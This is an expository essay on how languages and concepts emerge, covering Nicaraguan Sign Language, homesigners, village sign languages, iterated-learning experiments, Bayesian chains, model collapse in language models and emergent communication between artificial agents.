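Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, objects that splitting a movement into pieces is grammar only if signers use the same pieces consistently and combine them by rules, which the figures don't show. Getz also points out that mature sign languages, such as American Sign Language, usually express manner and path together, in a single movement with separable meaningful parts. On this view, the Nicaraguan sequences are a stage on the way to such movements. The third cohort's slightly lower figure for sequences would fit this view, but with ten people in a group, the difference may also be chance. A later analysis that Getz cites found that the first cohort usually followed their combined movements with a separate sign for manner or path, so the splitting had begun earlier than the table suggests.

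The children probably didn't invent the concept of rolling. Anyone who has watched a ball roll across a floor and then down a hill can see what the two events share. Homesigners can also show manner by itself. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes one who represented fluttering snowflakes by wiggling his fingers while keeping his hand in one place. The Nicaraguan signers had found a new way to express ideas they shared with everyone else. The repeated sign is a better candidate for a new abstraction, because it can link any two simultaneous things and nobody had shown it to them. But they surely already knew that two things can happen at once.

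### Left and right

In 2001 Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola reported another change, in how signers used the space around them. Signers normally make a sign in front of the chest, but they can make it off to one side to add grammatical information. If someone signs "see" and then "pay" toward the same spot, for example, the viewer can tell that both verbs concern the same man. Signers who had learned the language as young children, after its first years, used space this way much more often than those who had started the language.

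At first, signers did not agree on what the directions meant. Suppose a man on the signer's left gives something to a woman on the signer's right. Someone retelling the scene can keep left and right as they saw them, or turn the scene around, as if facing the same way as the people in it. Senghas found that signers who joined the community before 1983 used either layout, apparently at random. Those who joined later all turned the scene around. Neither layout is more accurate, but once signers used the same one, viewers could rely on it to tell who was on which side.

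Storytellers have a related problem, because if a signer acts out walking and then eating, the viewer may not know whether one man did both. Kocab, Pyers and Senghas (2015), in *Referential Shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, compared eight signers from the first cohort with ten from the second and found a shift from naming the characters toward placing them in different parts of the signing space, though again the idea that there were two men was not new.

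### What one child can do alone

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has compared homesigning children with their hearing mothers since the 1970s. The children order their gestures systematically and build some of them from smaller meaningful parts, while their families do neither. Once a child has settled on a sign for an object, the sign stays the same, but the parents' gestures for that object keep changing.

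In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) looked for a more basic property of language, the division of continuous ranges into distinct categories. English does this with "r" and "l". In sign languages, a finger either belongs to a handshape or doesn't. They studied videos of four American children, aged three years eight months to four years eleven months, playing with their mothers. They called a handshape "crisp" if it was clear which fingers belonged to it, and "sloppy" if any finger's position was ambiguous.

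Hearing people make crisp handshapes when a gesture has a fixed form, like the raised index finger that means "don't do it". When they point at a toy, the exact position of the other fingers doesn't matter, and the mothers' pointing was sloppier than their fixed gestures. The children's pointing was crisper than their mothers', and as crisp as their own fixed gestures. The sample is tiny, and two coders agreed on what was crisp only about three times in four, but the result still suggests what the children added. They had seen crisp handshapes, since they copied most of their fixed gestures from their mothers, and they seem to have extended this property from a few gestures to all of them.

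A homesigner can't develop a gesture system very far. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, note that the hearing people around homesigners use the gestures only with them. Nobody else depends on the system or passes it on to a younger learner.

### Sign languages in villages

New sign languages have also arisen in villages where many people are deaf. The best-studied is Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language in Israel, whose community had about 130 deaf members in 2012. Different families there often use different versions of a sign. The language also has very few pairs of signs that differ in only one small feature of form, as "pat" and "bat" do in English. People can evidently use a language daily for generations before it acquires every property linguists expect.

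*Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (Almeida-Silva, Nitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example, a sign language called Cena in the village of Várzea Queimada. About 900 people live there, and researchers have documented 34 of them as deaf from birth. The first known deaf villager was born in 1932. Deaf and hearing villagers use Cena to gossip, exchange recipes and discuss politics. Its dictionary lists 247 signs, which most signers make in the same way. Some are compounds of simpler signs.

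Cena is some evidence that a new sign language can develop grammar without outsiders bringing it in. Brazil's national sign language reached the village only in 1998, when Cena was already well established, and Almeida-Silva and colleagues find no meaningful borrowing from it. Part of the history rests on villagers' memories, but the village is isolated, so a foreign sign language could have come from few places. Hearing villagers also took part, so the deaf children did not develop Cena alone.

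### What the children had

The Nicaraguan children had no usable model of a language, but they had much else to draw on. Many of the new language's signs resemble the gestures that hearing Nicaraguans make as they talk. The children also arrived with their own homesigns. Their lessons exposed them to some Spanish, mainly as lip movements, and their teachers sometimes spelled words with their fingers. The new language's manual alphabet shows the influence of American Sign Language. William Stokoe, a pioneer of research on American Sign Language, doubted that the new language had developed without outside influence. Kegl avoided teaching the signers any sign language she knew, but they have had contact with foreign sign languages since the 1990s.

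None of this contained a finished grammar that the children could have copied. A few borrowed letters would not explain why signers began to sign the manner and path of a movement separately, or why children who arrived after 1983 settled on one layout for left and right. But the children also had human brains with inductive biases, companions of the same age, and strong reasons to talk to them. Researchers disagree about which of these contributed most to the language.

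Steven Pinker, a psychologist who argues that humans have an instinct for language, called the Nicaraguan case the only time anyone had seen a language created out of thin air. Kegl also credits an innate capacity. In her account, older pupils pooled their gestures into a system just good enough for young children to treat as a language, and those children made it as rich as any other language in a single generation. Senghas has argued instead that the language became more complex with each cohort. Michael Tomasello, another psychologist, emphasizes the social skills children use before they can talk, such as paying attention to an object together with someone and working out what that person intends.

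The homesign studies are good evidence for some innate contribution, since these children impose order that their mothers' gestures lack. Signers who never met also show similarities. The first three Nicaraguan cohorts tended to describe an event with two participants in several clauses, giving each verb only one person or animal, roughly as in "woman push, man fall". According to *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language*, second-generation Al-Sayyid signers and users of American Sign Language who learned their first language late do the same.

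An innate bias need not be knowledge of grammar. Getz observes that children might split up complex movements simply because they can't process much at once, and that the Nicaraguan findings don't rule this out. Senghas and colleagues make a more modest claim than Pinker does. They argue that children tend to break bundles of information into parts and arrange the parts in sequence, and they reject only the view that language gets these properties entirely from culture.

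The community clearly mattered too, because deaf children in Nicaragua before 1977 had the same kind of brains but no sign language. Almeida-Silva and colleagues conclude that both explanations are necessary, and that children's craving for interaction activates an innate capacity. This is probably right, but it doesn't establish how much each contributes. Researchers can separate the two more cleanly in the laboratory, where they control what each learner in a chain sees.

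### Beliefs and hidden objects

Everything so far concerns new ways to express ideas people already had, but a smaller set of experiments suggests that the new language also changed how its users think.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult Nicaraguan signers for two years and tested whether they understood false beliefs. In the test story, two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves it. To predict where the boy who left will look when he returns, the signer has to understand that he believes something untrue. According to Scientific American, the researchers presented the story as a series of pictures and asked the signers to choose the last one, so the test needed very little language. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as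 "think" and "know", and failed the test. When people's language developed over the two years, their understanding of false beliefs developed too.

The difficulty seems to be specific to beliefs. Adult homesigners can work out what someone else is able to see. They also pass a test in which a photograph no longer matches the scene, so they understand that a representation can be out of date. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) came to a similar conclusion in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, a study of 35 deaf young people in Peru.

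The philosopher Endre Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, questions whether such tests show a real deficit. He argues that researchers should weigh a failed picture test against the complicated social lives these people manage every day. This is a fair warning against saying that the first cohort could not understand other minds. But the failures are hard to attribute to confusing instructions, because deaf children's language skills predict how well they do even on tests designed to use as few words as possible, as *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) notes. The most cautious reading is that signers with few words for beliefs have trouble reasoning explicitly about false beliefs.

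It is less clear that anyone in Nicaragua invented the concept of a belief. Hearing Nicaraguans already had it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the first person in the deaf community to use the signs for "think" and "know" already understood false beliefs or came to understand them by using the signs. Members of the first cohort who improved later may have learned the concept from other signers, much as hearing children learn it from conversation.

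The other experiment gives a stronger case. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) compared first-cohort signers, then in their thirties, with second-cohort signers in their twenties. Both groups learned the language at the same age, but the second learned it about ten years later, when it was more complex. The researchers hid an object in a room with one brightly coloured wall, which participants had to use as a landmark to find the object (Wesleyan University, *Shusterman's Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication*). In one task the researchers disoriented the participants before the search, and in the other they rotated the array of hiding places.

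The second cohort did better on both tasks. Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) quotes Pyers as saying that the younger signers performed as well as the average college undergraduate, while the older signers fell between them and children. Signers who marked left and right more consistently were also better at finding the object when disoriented. Pyers told National Geographic that the skill should depend on acquiring a language, whichever one. *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar view from work with deaf homesigning children in Istanbul.

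This is a correlation, and something else may have changed in Managua over those ten years. But the two groups shared a culture and had both signed since childhood, which rules out the most obvious alternatives. If the explanation is right, the children who settled on a convention for left and right also gave themselves a better way to think about where things are. They could hardly have learned the convention from the first cohort, who didn't have it, so the second cohort may have formed a spatial concept that was missing from their language input, though people elsewhere already had it. The concept was a modest addition, and nothing in the Nicaraguan studies resembles a change of framework.

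### Numbers above three

Some learners did not develop certain concepts even though they lived among people who used them constantly. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four Nicaraguan homesigners in their twenties who used neither Spanish nor Nicaraguan Sign Language. They had paid jobs and hearing friends and, unlike the Pirahã, lived in a society that counts. All four could identify banknotes and judge their relative value. Three of the four did better than chance on every money task, including comparing nine ten-unit coins with a hundred-unit note.

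The homesigners held up fingers to show the number of things when they retold short animated stories, but not always the right number. For a scene with ten sheep, one held up nine. The researchers then showed them cards with up to 30 items, with no time limit, and analysed their answers for sets of up to 20. They were always right for one to four items, but they gave the exact number on only 44% of all cards with more than three. When they saw each card for only a second or two, this fell to 31%, close to the 34% scored by hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school. With unlimited time, the hearing group could count and did well. Two deaf users of American Sign Language also did well, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the homesigners' errors.

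The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number and that taking one object away changes it, but they had no reliable way to communicate that number. An experimenter put objects in a box, held up the matching number of fingers, and then stirred the objects, added some or took one away. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. When it changed, they never repeated the gesture and nearly always adjusted it in the right direction.

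Other tasks needed no gestures for number. The homesigners had to lay out as many disks as the experimenter had, or knock on her fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. They were right 93% of the time for numbers up to three and 33% of the time for larger numbers, where both comparison groups scored above 90%. The sample is as small as in the handshape study, but the gap is wide and recurs across tasks.

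These results support Carey's view that children build their understanding of exact numbers on a memorized list of counting words. Spaepen and colleagues more cautiously suggest that tally marks, written numerals or other features of language might also serve this purpose. The homesigners were surrounded by prices and coins that depended on exact numbers, but this did not give them a general method for finding an exact number.

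The homesigners even had a large part of the method. When the disks were in view, they often matched a finger to each disk and used those fingers to decide how many to put down. With this help, they were right on 61% of the larger sets and otherwise off by only one or two. They didn't place each of their own disks next to one of the experimenter's, which would have made the two sets equal without counting. When the experimenter knocked on their fists, none of them matched a finger to each knock, though this would have helped even more because there was nothing to look back at. Two of the more capable homesigners didn't move their hands even when the experimenter switched to tapping toes.

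## What does passing a language from learner to learner add?

Each cohort of Nicaraguan signers learned from the one before, and the language gained structure. Nobody controlled what each child saw, so it is hard to tell how much transmission itself contributed. Researchers can isolate this effect in the laboratory through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. The first person in a chain studies a language that the experimenter made up, then takes a test on it. Their answers, including mistakes, become the language that the second person studies, and so on down the chain. Each person sees only part of the language, a limit called the transmission bottleneck. A word that a learner hasn't seen can survive only if the learner can guess it from the others.

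Researchers first simulated such chains on computers in the late 1990s. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reports that the learners ranged from neural networks to programs that wrote explicit grammars, but the results were similar. As a random language passed down the chain, it became compositional, so the meaning of a message followed from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Up to a point, this happened faster when each learner saw less of the language.

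### An alien language for 27 pictures

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tried the same thing with university students. The students learned an "alien" language for 27 pictures, each showing a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling. At the start, every picture had its own random word of two to four syllables. Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then typed a word for all 27. The next student studied a new random selection of 14 pictures, with the words the previous student had typed for them. The experimenters ran four chains of ten students. Nobody guessed that their words came from another participant, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

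The languages became much easier to learn, but they did so by losing words, and the four chains ended with two, four, five and four words. Toward the end of some chains, students gave every picture exactly the same word as their predecessor had, including the 13 pictures they hadn't studied. In one chain, the remaining words came to cover broad categories. By the fourth generation, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally. Two generations later, *poi* covered most spiralling things, with exceptions such as *tupim* for red spiralling triangles and squares. By the eighth generation the exceptions had gone, and only bouncing things still had a separate word for each shape. All four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours, and one student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

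In a second experiment, the researchers added a filter. If a student had used one word for several pictures, the next student saw that word with only one of them, chosen at random. A student who called everything *poi* would pass on a single example. The students had the same task as before and could not have known about the filter. These chains ended with between 12 and 23 words, and in one of them the words had meaningful parts. Words for blue things began with *l*, words for spiralling things ended in *pilu*, and the middle of the word gave the shape. In the ninth generation, only *renana*, for a bouncing red circle, broke the pattern. The increase in structure varied widely among the four chains, so this language is probably a favourable example.

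The students already spoke a language that builds words and sentences from parts. Kirby and colleagues answer that this cannot fully explain the results, because similar students merged words in one experiment and assembled them from parts in the other. This is a fair reply, but human languages contain both broad words and compound ones, so the students may have already known both solutions. A later experiment that Kirby describes was presented as a series of separate memory games, not as a language. People watched sequences of 12 coloured lights and reproduced each one straight away. The sequences in a chain still came to share recognisable chunks, which made them easier to remember.

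In the picture experiments, the chains produced a system of labels that no student had set out to design, but the students already had the concepts of blue, triangle and spiralling. Even the category labelled *tuge* comes only from ignoring two of the three features that the experimenters had built into the pictures.

### Why structure needs more than learning

The filter stands in for a listener. If a speaker calls everything *poi*, a listener can't tell which thing the speaker means. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), by Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith, replaced the filter with communication between people. Pairs of people learned words for 12 pictures (three shapes, each with four textures) and then took turns describing a picture so that their partner could pick it out. The next pair learned the words that one member of the previous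 pair had ended up using. These languages became compositional, for instance with a prefix for the shape and a suffix for the texture. When the same two people stayed for the whole experiment, they mostly kept the original random words, because they had time to memorise all 12 and could already use them to identify each picture.

The explanation is a trade-off between simplicity and usefulness. A language with one word for everything has a very short description but is useless for communication. A language with an unrelated word for each meaning is useful, but learners must memorise it item by item. A compositional language lies between them, because a learner needs only the parts and the rule for combining them.

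A simulation from the same project shows how this works in learners with no native language. It had four meanings, such as a blue square or a red circle, and four possible words, each two letters long and written in a two-letter alphabet. A language assigns a word to each meaning, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible languages. Four of them use a single word for everything, and 24 give each meaning its own word. Eight of those 24 are compositional, meaning that one letter indicates the colour and the other the shape. The simulated learners preferred languages with short grammars. With learning alone, the chains ended up with one word for everything, and with communication alone they ended up with unrelated words. Only learning and communication together led to compositional languages. So habits from a native language are not necessary for the result. But a programmer could have listed all 256 languages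 before the first learner started, and the chain only made some of them more common.

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, dispute that new learners are needed for a language to become structured. They suspected that Kirby's pairs kept their random words only because each person had a single partner and a short, fixed list of pictures. In their experiment, six groups of four Dutch speakers played a similar game in rotating pairs for about two hours, describing unfamiliar shapes that moved across a screen. The number of scenes grew from 8 to 23. Nobody joined or left the groups, but the languages still became steadily more structured. In one group, *hakima-hi-mwahp* meant that a particular shape was moving up and to the right. *Hakima* started as a label for one scene and spread to every scene with that shape.

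This experiment left participants more to decide than the earlier ones did, because the shapes could move at any of 16 angles and nothing on the screen grouped the angles. The group that said *hakima* distinguished up from down and left from right. Another group distinguished seven directions, each with a one-letter ending. Dutch speakers already had the first group's categories, but the second group settled on a set that came from neither the experimenters nor everyday Dutch.

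When Raviv and colleagues pooled data from 24 groups, languages had more structure the more partners people had talked to, and the number of scenes had no additional effect. However, *Social Group Effects on the Emergence of Communicative Conventions and Language Complexity* (Atkinson, Mills and Smith, 2019) found no evidence that communicating with more people made conventions easier for outsiders to interpret. The two teams measured different things, so it is still unclear how much the number of partners matters. Structure can probably arise wherever people need to be understood and cannot memorise every label.

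Two further results bear on the dispute over what the Nicaraguan children contributed. Kirby reports that when hearing adults passed on gestures for a moving ball, those in some chains began to show its manner and its path separately, as the younger Nicaraguan signers did. So adults in a chain can do at least some of what the youngest signers did. Children in an experiment like the one with the alien words made simple regular languages but no compositional ones, which the experimenters attributed to the children's weaker learning.

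### Where a chain ends up

How much of the final language comes from the learners, and how much from the passing on? Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish answered this mathematically in 2007 for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each language before hearing anything. The prior expresses its inductive bias. After hearing some data *d*, it gives each language *h* a new probability, the posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that a speaker of *h* would produce *d*:

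P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior of 0.6 and B a prior of 0.4. Each learner hears one word from the previous learner. The word matches the speaker's language with probability 0.9 and otherwise belongs to the other language. A learner who hears an A word gives A the probability

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93,

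and a learner who hears a B word gives A the probability

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14.

The learner then picks a language at random with these probabilities, which statisticians call sampling from the posterior. If the previous speaker used A, the learner also picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. If the previous speaker used B, the learner picks A with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.22.

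If many chains start with a speaker of B, 22% of them use A after one generation, 36% after two, 54% after five and 59% after ten. The share settles at 60%, which is the prior, and would do so from any starting point. It stays there because each generation of learners reproduces it on average. If 60 of 100 speakers use A and 40 use B, then on average 54 A speakers and 4 B speakers produce an A word. So 58 learners hear an A word, and 93% of them, or 54, choose A. The other 42 learners hear a B word, and 14% of them, or 6, choose A, which brings the total back to 60.

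This result holds for any number of languages that the learners can move between. The starting language gradually loses its influence, and the chain ends up reflecting the learners' priors. It can therefore expose a bias that no single learner's data showed. Each learner in the example heard one word, which mostly reflected the speaker before them, and nobody was given the figures 60 and 40. But if the learners give a third language a prior of one in a million, they will end up speaking it one time in a million, and if they cannot represent it, they will never speak it. Under these conditions, passing a language on adds no concept that the learners were not already disposed to form.

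The conditions given in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) are strict. All the learners share the same prior and the same beliefs about how speakers produce data, and each samples from its posterior. The result in the example changes if the learners always choose the most probable language instead. When words match the speaker's language nine times in ten, everyone adopts whichever language they hear, and the long-run share of A is one half. When words match only 55% of the time, the evidence is too weak to overcome even a mild prior preference for A, so everyone chooses A whatever they hear. In a similar model of regular and irregular grammar that Kirby describes, the strength of the learners' bias did not affect the resulting languages, but seeing less data made the languages more regular.

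The result also fails if something outside the learners affects what gets passed on, as the filter and the listeners did in the experiments. It fails too if learners get evidence from the world as well as from their predecessors, as scientists do. An observation can move a whole scientific community away from what its members first found plausible.

The most interesting failure for the invention of concepts is a prior that changes from one learner to the next. If one learner names a useful pattern and the next treats the name as a primitive, later learners can build on it, as the five-symbol mind built on its named groups. A late learner may then reach ideas that the first would practically never have found.

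### Reading out a language model's prior

If a chain converges to its learners' prior, running the chain can reveal that prior. Zhu and Griffiths applied this idea to GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, without changing its weights. To estimate its prior for how long men live, for example, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew a new age at random between one and the predicted lifespan and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question.

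In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and estimated how often the coin would come up heads. That estimate then set the chance of heads for the next ten tosses. The chains of estimates started from coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but they drifted toward coins that nearly always landed on the same side, as chains of people's estimates also do. Ten tosses largely determine a sensible estimate, so the bias is hard to see in a single answer, but it accumulates over the steps.

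The method relies on GPT-4 answering prompts as a Bayesian learner would, which is only approximately true. Zhu and Griffiths also compared its results with people's by eye. Finally, the method reveals only the model's prior assumptions. When they asked about the date of the first Mars colony, the answers reflected assumptions GPT-4 had acquired from training on a great deal of human speculation.

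### Chains of neural networks and language models

Other researchers have used chains to make networks develop more structure. In 2020, Yi Ren and colleagues had small neural networks play a communication game and regularly replaced them with new networks that first learned from the old networks' messages. The messages became more compositional. More recently, a similar approach has helped models that connect images with text handle combinations of features better.

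Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, repeated the human experiments with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. Two copies of the model learned random words for combinations of shape, colour and number, such as two green circles. The prompt listed these features in text instead of showing pictures. The copies were given words for 15 of the 27 combinations, took turns describing and guessing for four rounds, and then labelled all 27. Across 15 runs, the languages became more structured as the models communicated. In the most structured language, *su* stood for one object, *pepi* for two and *pitite* for three. Shapes also had their own syllables, but colours were poorly marked.

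The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations. The languages became easier for the models to learn, as in the human chains. But the words grew longer, the models communicated no better, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. The rise in structure across generations was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the researchers always passed on the more structured of the two models' vocabularies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that long words put little burden on the models because the whole vocabulary fits in the prompt, and that failed guesses put too little pressure on them to keep words distinct. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so there was no reason to expect these chains to settle on the models' prior. A follow-up in 2025 compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs.

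### Model collapse

Language models increasingly learn from text that other language models wrote, which makes the web a kind of chain from learner to learner. When a model repeatedly trains on its own output, rare words and ideas disappear and the text becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, argue that the theory of iterated learning predicts what disappears and in what order.

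The researchers used two models with about seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral. In every generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each generation therefore had the same starting bias, as the theory requires. After ten generations, Llama 2's use of irregular English verb forms had fallen by 43%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly remained until the end. Rhetorical questions disappeared sooner than plain statements with a subject, verb and object.

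The main test measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. Ordinary human text scored 0.43. Llama 2's text started at 0.41, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation barely changed the final score, which was 0.33. When another model kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content, the final score was 0.48. Guo and colleagues compare this selection to the need to be understood, which had kept words distinct in the human experiments.

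The contrast between the two filters is convincing, and it suggests that model collapse depends on how the text is filtered before training. The evidence for the initial rise is weaker. To test whether the rise was just the removal of irregularities, the researchers also started from artificially regular text, but there the score only rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before it fell. The loss of rare forms is partly due to the settings used to generate the passages, which discarded the least likely tokens at every step. Nothing in the results looks like a new concept. The chains regularised what the models knew and lost some of it, and "wringed" applies an old rule to one more verb.

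### Can a pretrained model stand in for a learner without language?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe language models as relatively unbiased learners of language because nobody programmed a grammar into them. But Llama 3 had read far more human language than any person ever will before it saw its first alien word, and the prompt told it that the things to be named had a shape, a colour and a number. When it reused *pepi* for every pair of objects, it was following a pattern found in nearly every sentence of its training text. The experiment shows how such a model regularises a code, but it can't show that a learner without language would arrive at the idea of building messages from parts.

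People in the laboratory have the same problem, but they can be compared with homesigners, who never had a language to copy. A model comparable to homesigners would have to learn from data containing no human language, or from text whose contents the researchers controlled. Small networks that start with random weights meet this condition, and so do the simulated learners with their 256 languages, though in both cases the programmer still decides what there is to talk about.

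## When artificial agents invent a code, do they also invent concepts?

If two small neural networks start with random weights and develop a code, the code can only come from their task, their design, and chance. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied this as emergent communication, in which artificial agents develop a code because a shared task rewards it, without anyone teaching them a language. The agents often invent a code that works. It is harder to say whether they invent concepts, because a new symbol can stand for something that was already in the input. In most of the experiments, the agents only divided up possibilities that the designers had supplied, but in a few they drew distinctions that nobody had listed for them.

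### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn the same reward if the receiver chooses it. The signals have no meaning at the start. Players who swapped two signals throughout their code would do equally well, so which signal stands for which state is arbitrary.

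Players need very little intelligence to find a code, as Skyrms argued in *Signals* (2008). Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved this in *Learning to signal* for the simplest case, with two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both players return their balls to the urns they came from, and after a win each adds another ball of the same kind.

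Suppose that the state is 2, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to draw 2. They have won by luck, but the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two 2s and one 1. The next time the state is 2, they will win with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61,

up from one half. In state 1 they will do slightly worse for a while, because A now tends to produce the wrong act. They win through A with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and through B with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so three in five of their wins in state 1 will reinforce B. One lucky win therefore pushes A toward state 2 and B toward state 1. Argiento and colleagues showed that the share of wins approaches 100% with probability one, and that the players end up with each of the two perfect codes half of the time. With three or more states, players can also get stuck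 with a code in which two states share a signal.

The players in these games cannot discover a state, because the modeller has listed them all, but they can group states together. One of Skyrms's examples has three states, two signals and two acts. The states could be heavy rain, drizzle and dry weather, and the receiver's acts could be taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. The best code then gives drizzle the same signal as heavy rain if the receiver is better off taking the umbrella in drizzle, and the same signal as dry weather if not. In simulations, the players find the better grouping whatever the payoffs are.

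A signal for "rain or drizzle" groups cases together and the players reuse it, so it is a concept in a modest sense, like the category that *tuge* came to cover in the alien language. But there are only three ways to sort three states into two groups, and anyone can find the best one from the payoff table. Skyrms also describes a game with questions, in which the receiver signals which of two divisions of the states the sender should observe, but the modeller still supplies both divisions.

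### From urns to neural networks

Since the mid-2010s, most researchers in the field have used neural networks instead of urns. The sender's network takes in what the sender sees, computes a probability for each symbol, and draws one at random. After the game, the training program changes the network's weights, written θ, by

Δθ = α *R* ∇θ log π(*m* | *s*).

Here π(*m* | *s*) is the probability the network gave message *m* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. ∇θ log π(*m* | *s*) is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the message more likely in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely. The program adjusts the receiver in the same way. Both updates use a policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning.

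As with the urns, the first successes are luck. But each urn was for a single state, while a network uses the same weights for every picture. When a symbol earns a reward for one picture, the network also becomes more likely to use it for pictures it processes similarly, so the network's inductive bias affects how far the symbol's use spreads.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used this rule in a game with photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw the same two photographs, which showed different kinds of things. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the photographs in random order and had to pick the target. After training, the agents succeeded in 99% to 100% of games.

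To learn what the symbols stood for, the researchers grouped the 463 kinds by the symbol that the sender used most often for each, and compared these groups with 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons. In the best run, 46% of the kinds belonged to the most common category in their group, 27 percentage points above chance. One type of sender used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things.

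These agents received the output of a vision network instead of the photographs themselves. The network had already learned to recognise kinds of objects from pictures labelled by people, so its outputs for different animals were presumably similar before the game began. The agents may therefore not have discovered the concept of a living thing.

Lazaridou and colleagues then made the game harder by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of thing, for example a Chihuahua to the sender and a Boston terrier to the receiver. The agents could no longer rely on the details of a single photograph, so they should have had to communicate about dogs in general. In one matched pair of set-ups, the symbols' agreement with human categories rose from 41% to 45%, but its margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21, so this is weak evidence that the symbols had become more conceptual.

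Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated each game 100 times. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the internal representations of the sender, the receiver and the original vision network, then correlated these similarities between networks. In successful runs of the easier game, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98) but only weakly with the vision network's (0.33). Two photographs of avocados were similar in the vision network's output (0.82) but dissimilar in the sender's representations (−0.27). A cabin in a field and a telephone went from unrelated (0.02) to nearly identical (0.94).

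The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the easier game still picked the target 95% of the time, and agents trained on the harder one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept the same two patches of noise but made the other one the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. So the symbols did not name objects. A symbol might have meant, for example, that the target had the higher value on some combination of the vision network's outputs, which can be true of noise as well as photographs.

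Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any concepts of objects, and the noise test is convincing evidence for this. However, the agents did develop a method of comparing two inputs that worked for almost any input they received, and neither the designers nor the photograph labels had specified it. This method may be a small new abstraction, even though people have no name for it and would have no use for it outside the game.

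### How researchers got readable codes

Other researchers described objects to the agents as lists of features, which makes a code easier to interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used 64 imaginary objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answerer agent saw an object. A questioner agent could not see the object but knew which two of its attributes to report. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The reward was 1 if the questioner got both attributes right and −10 otherwise. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

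The agents solved the game almost perfectly for the objects they had trained on, whatever vocabulary they had. When each had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. A filled red triangle, for example, was either 14 followed by 31 or 40 followed by 1. Objects the agents had never seen had no agreed pair, and the questioner got both attributes right for only 25.6% of them.

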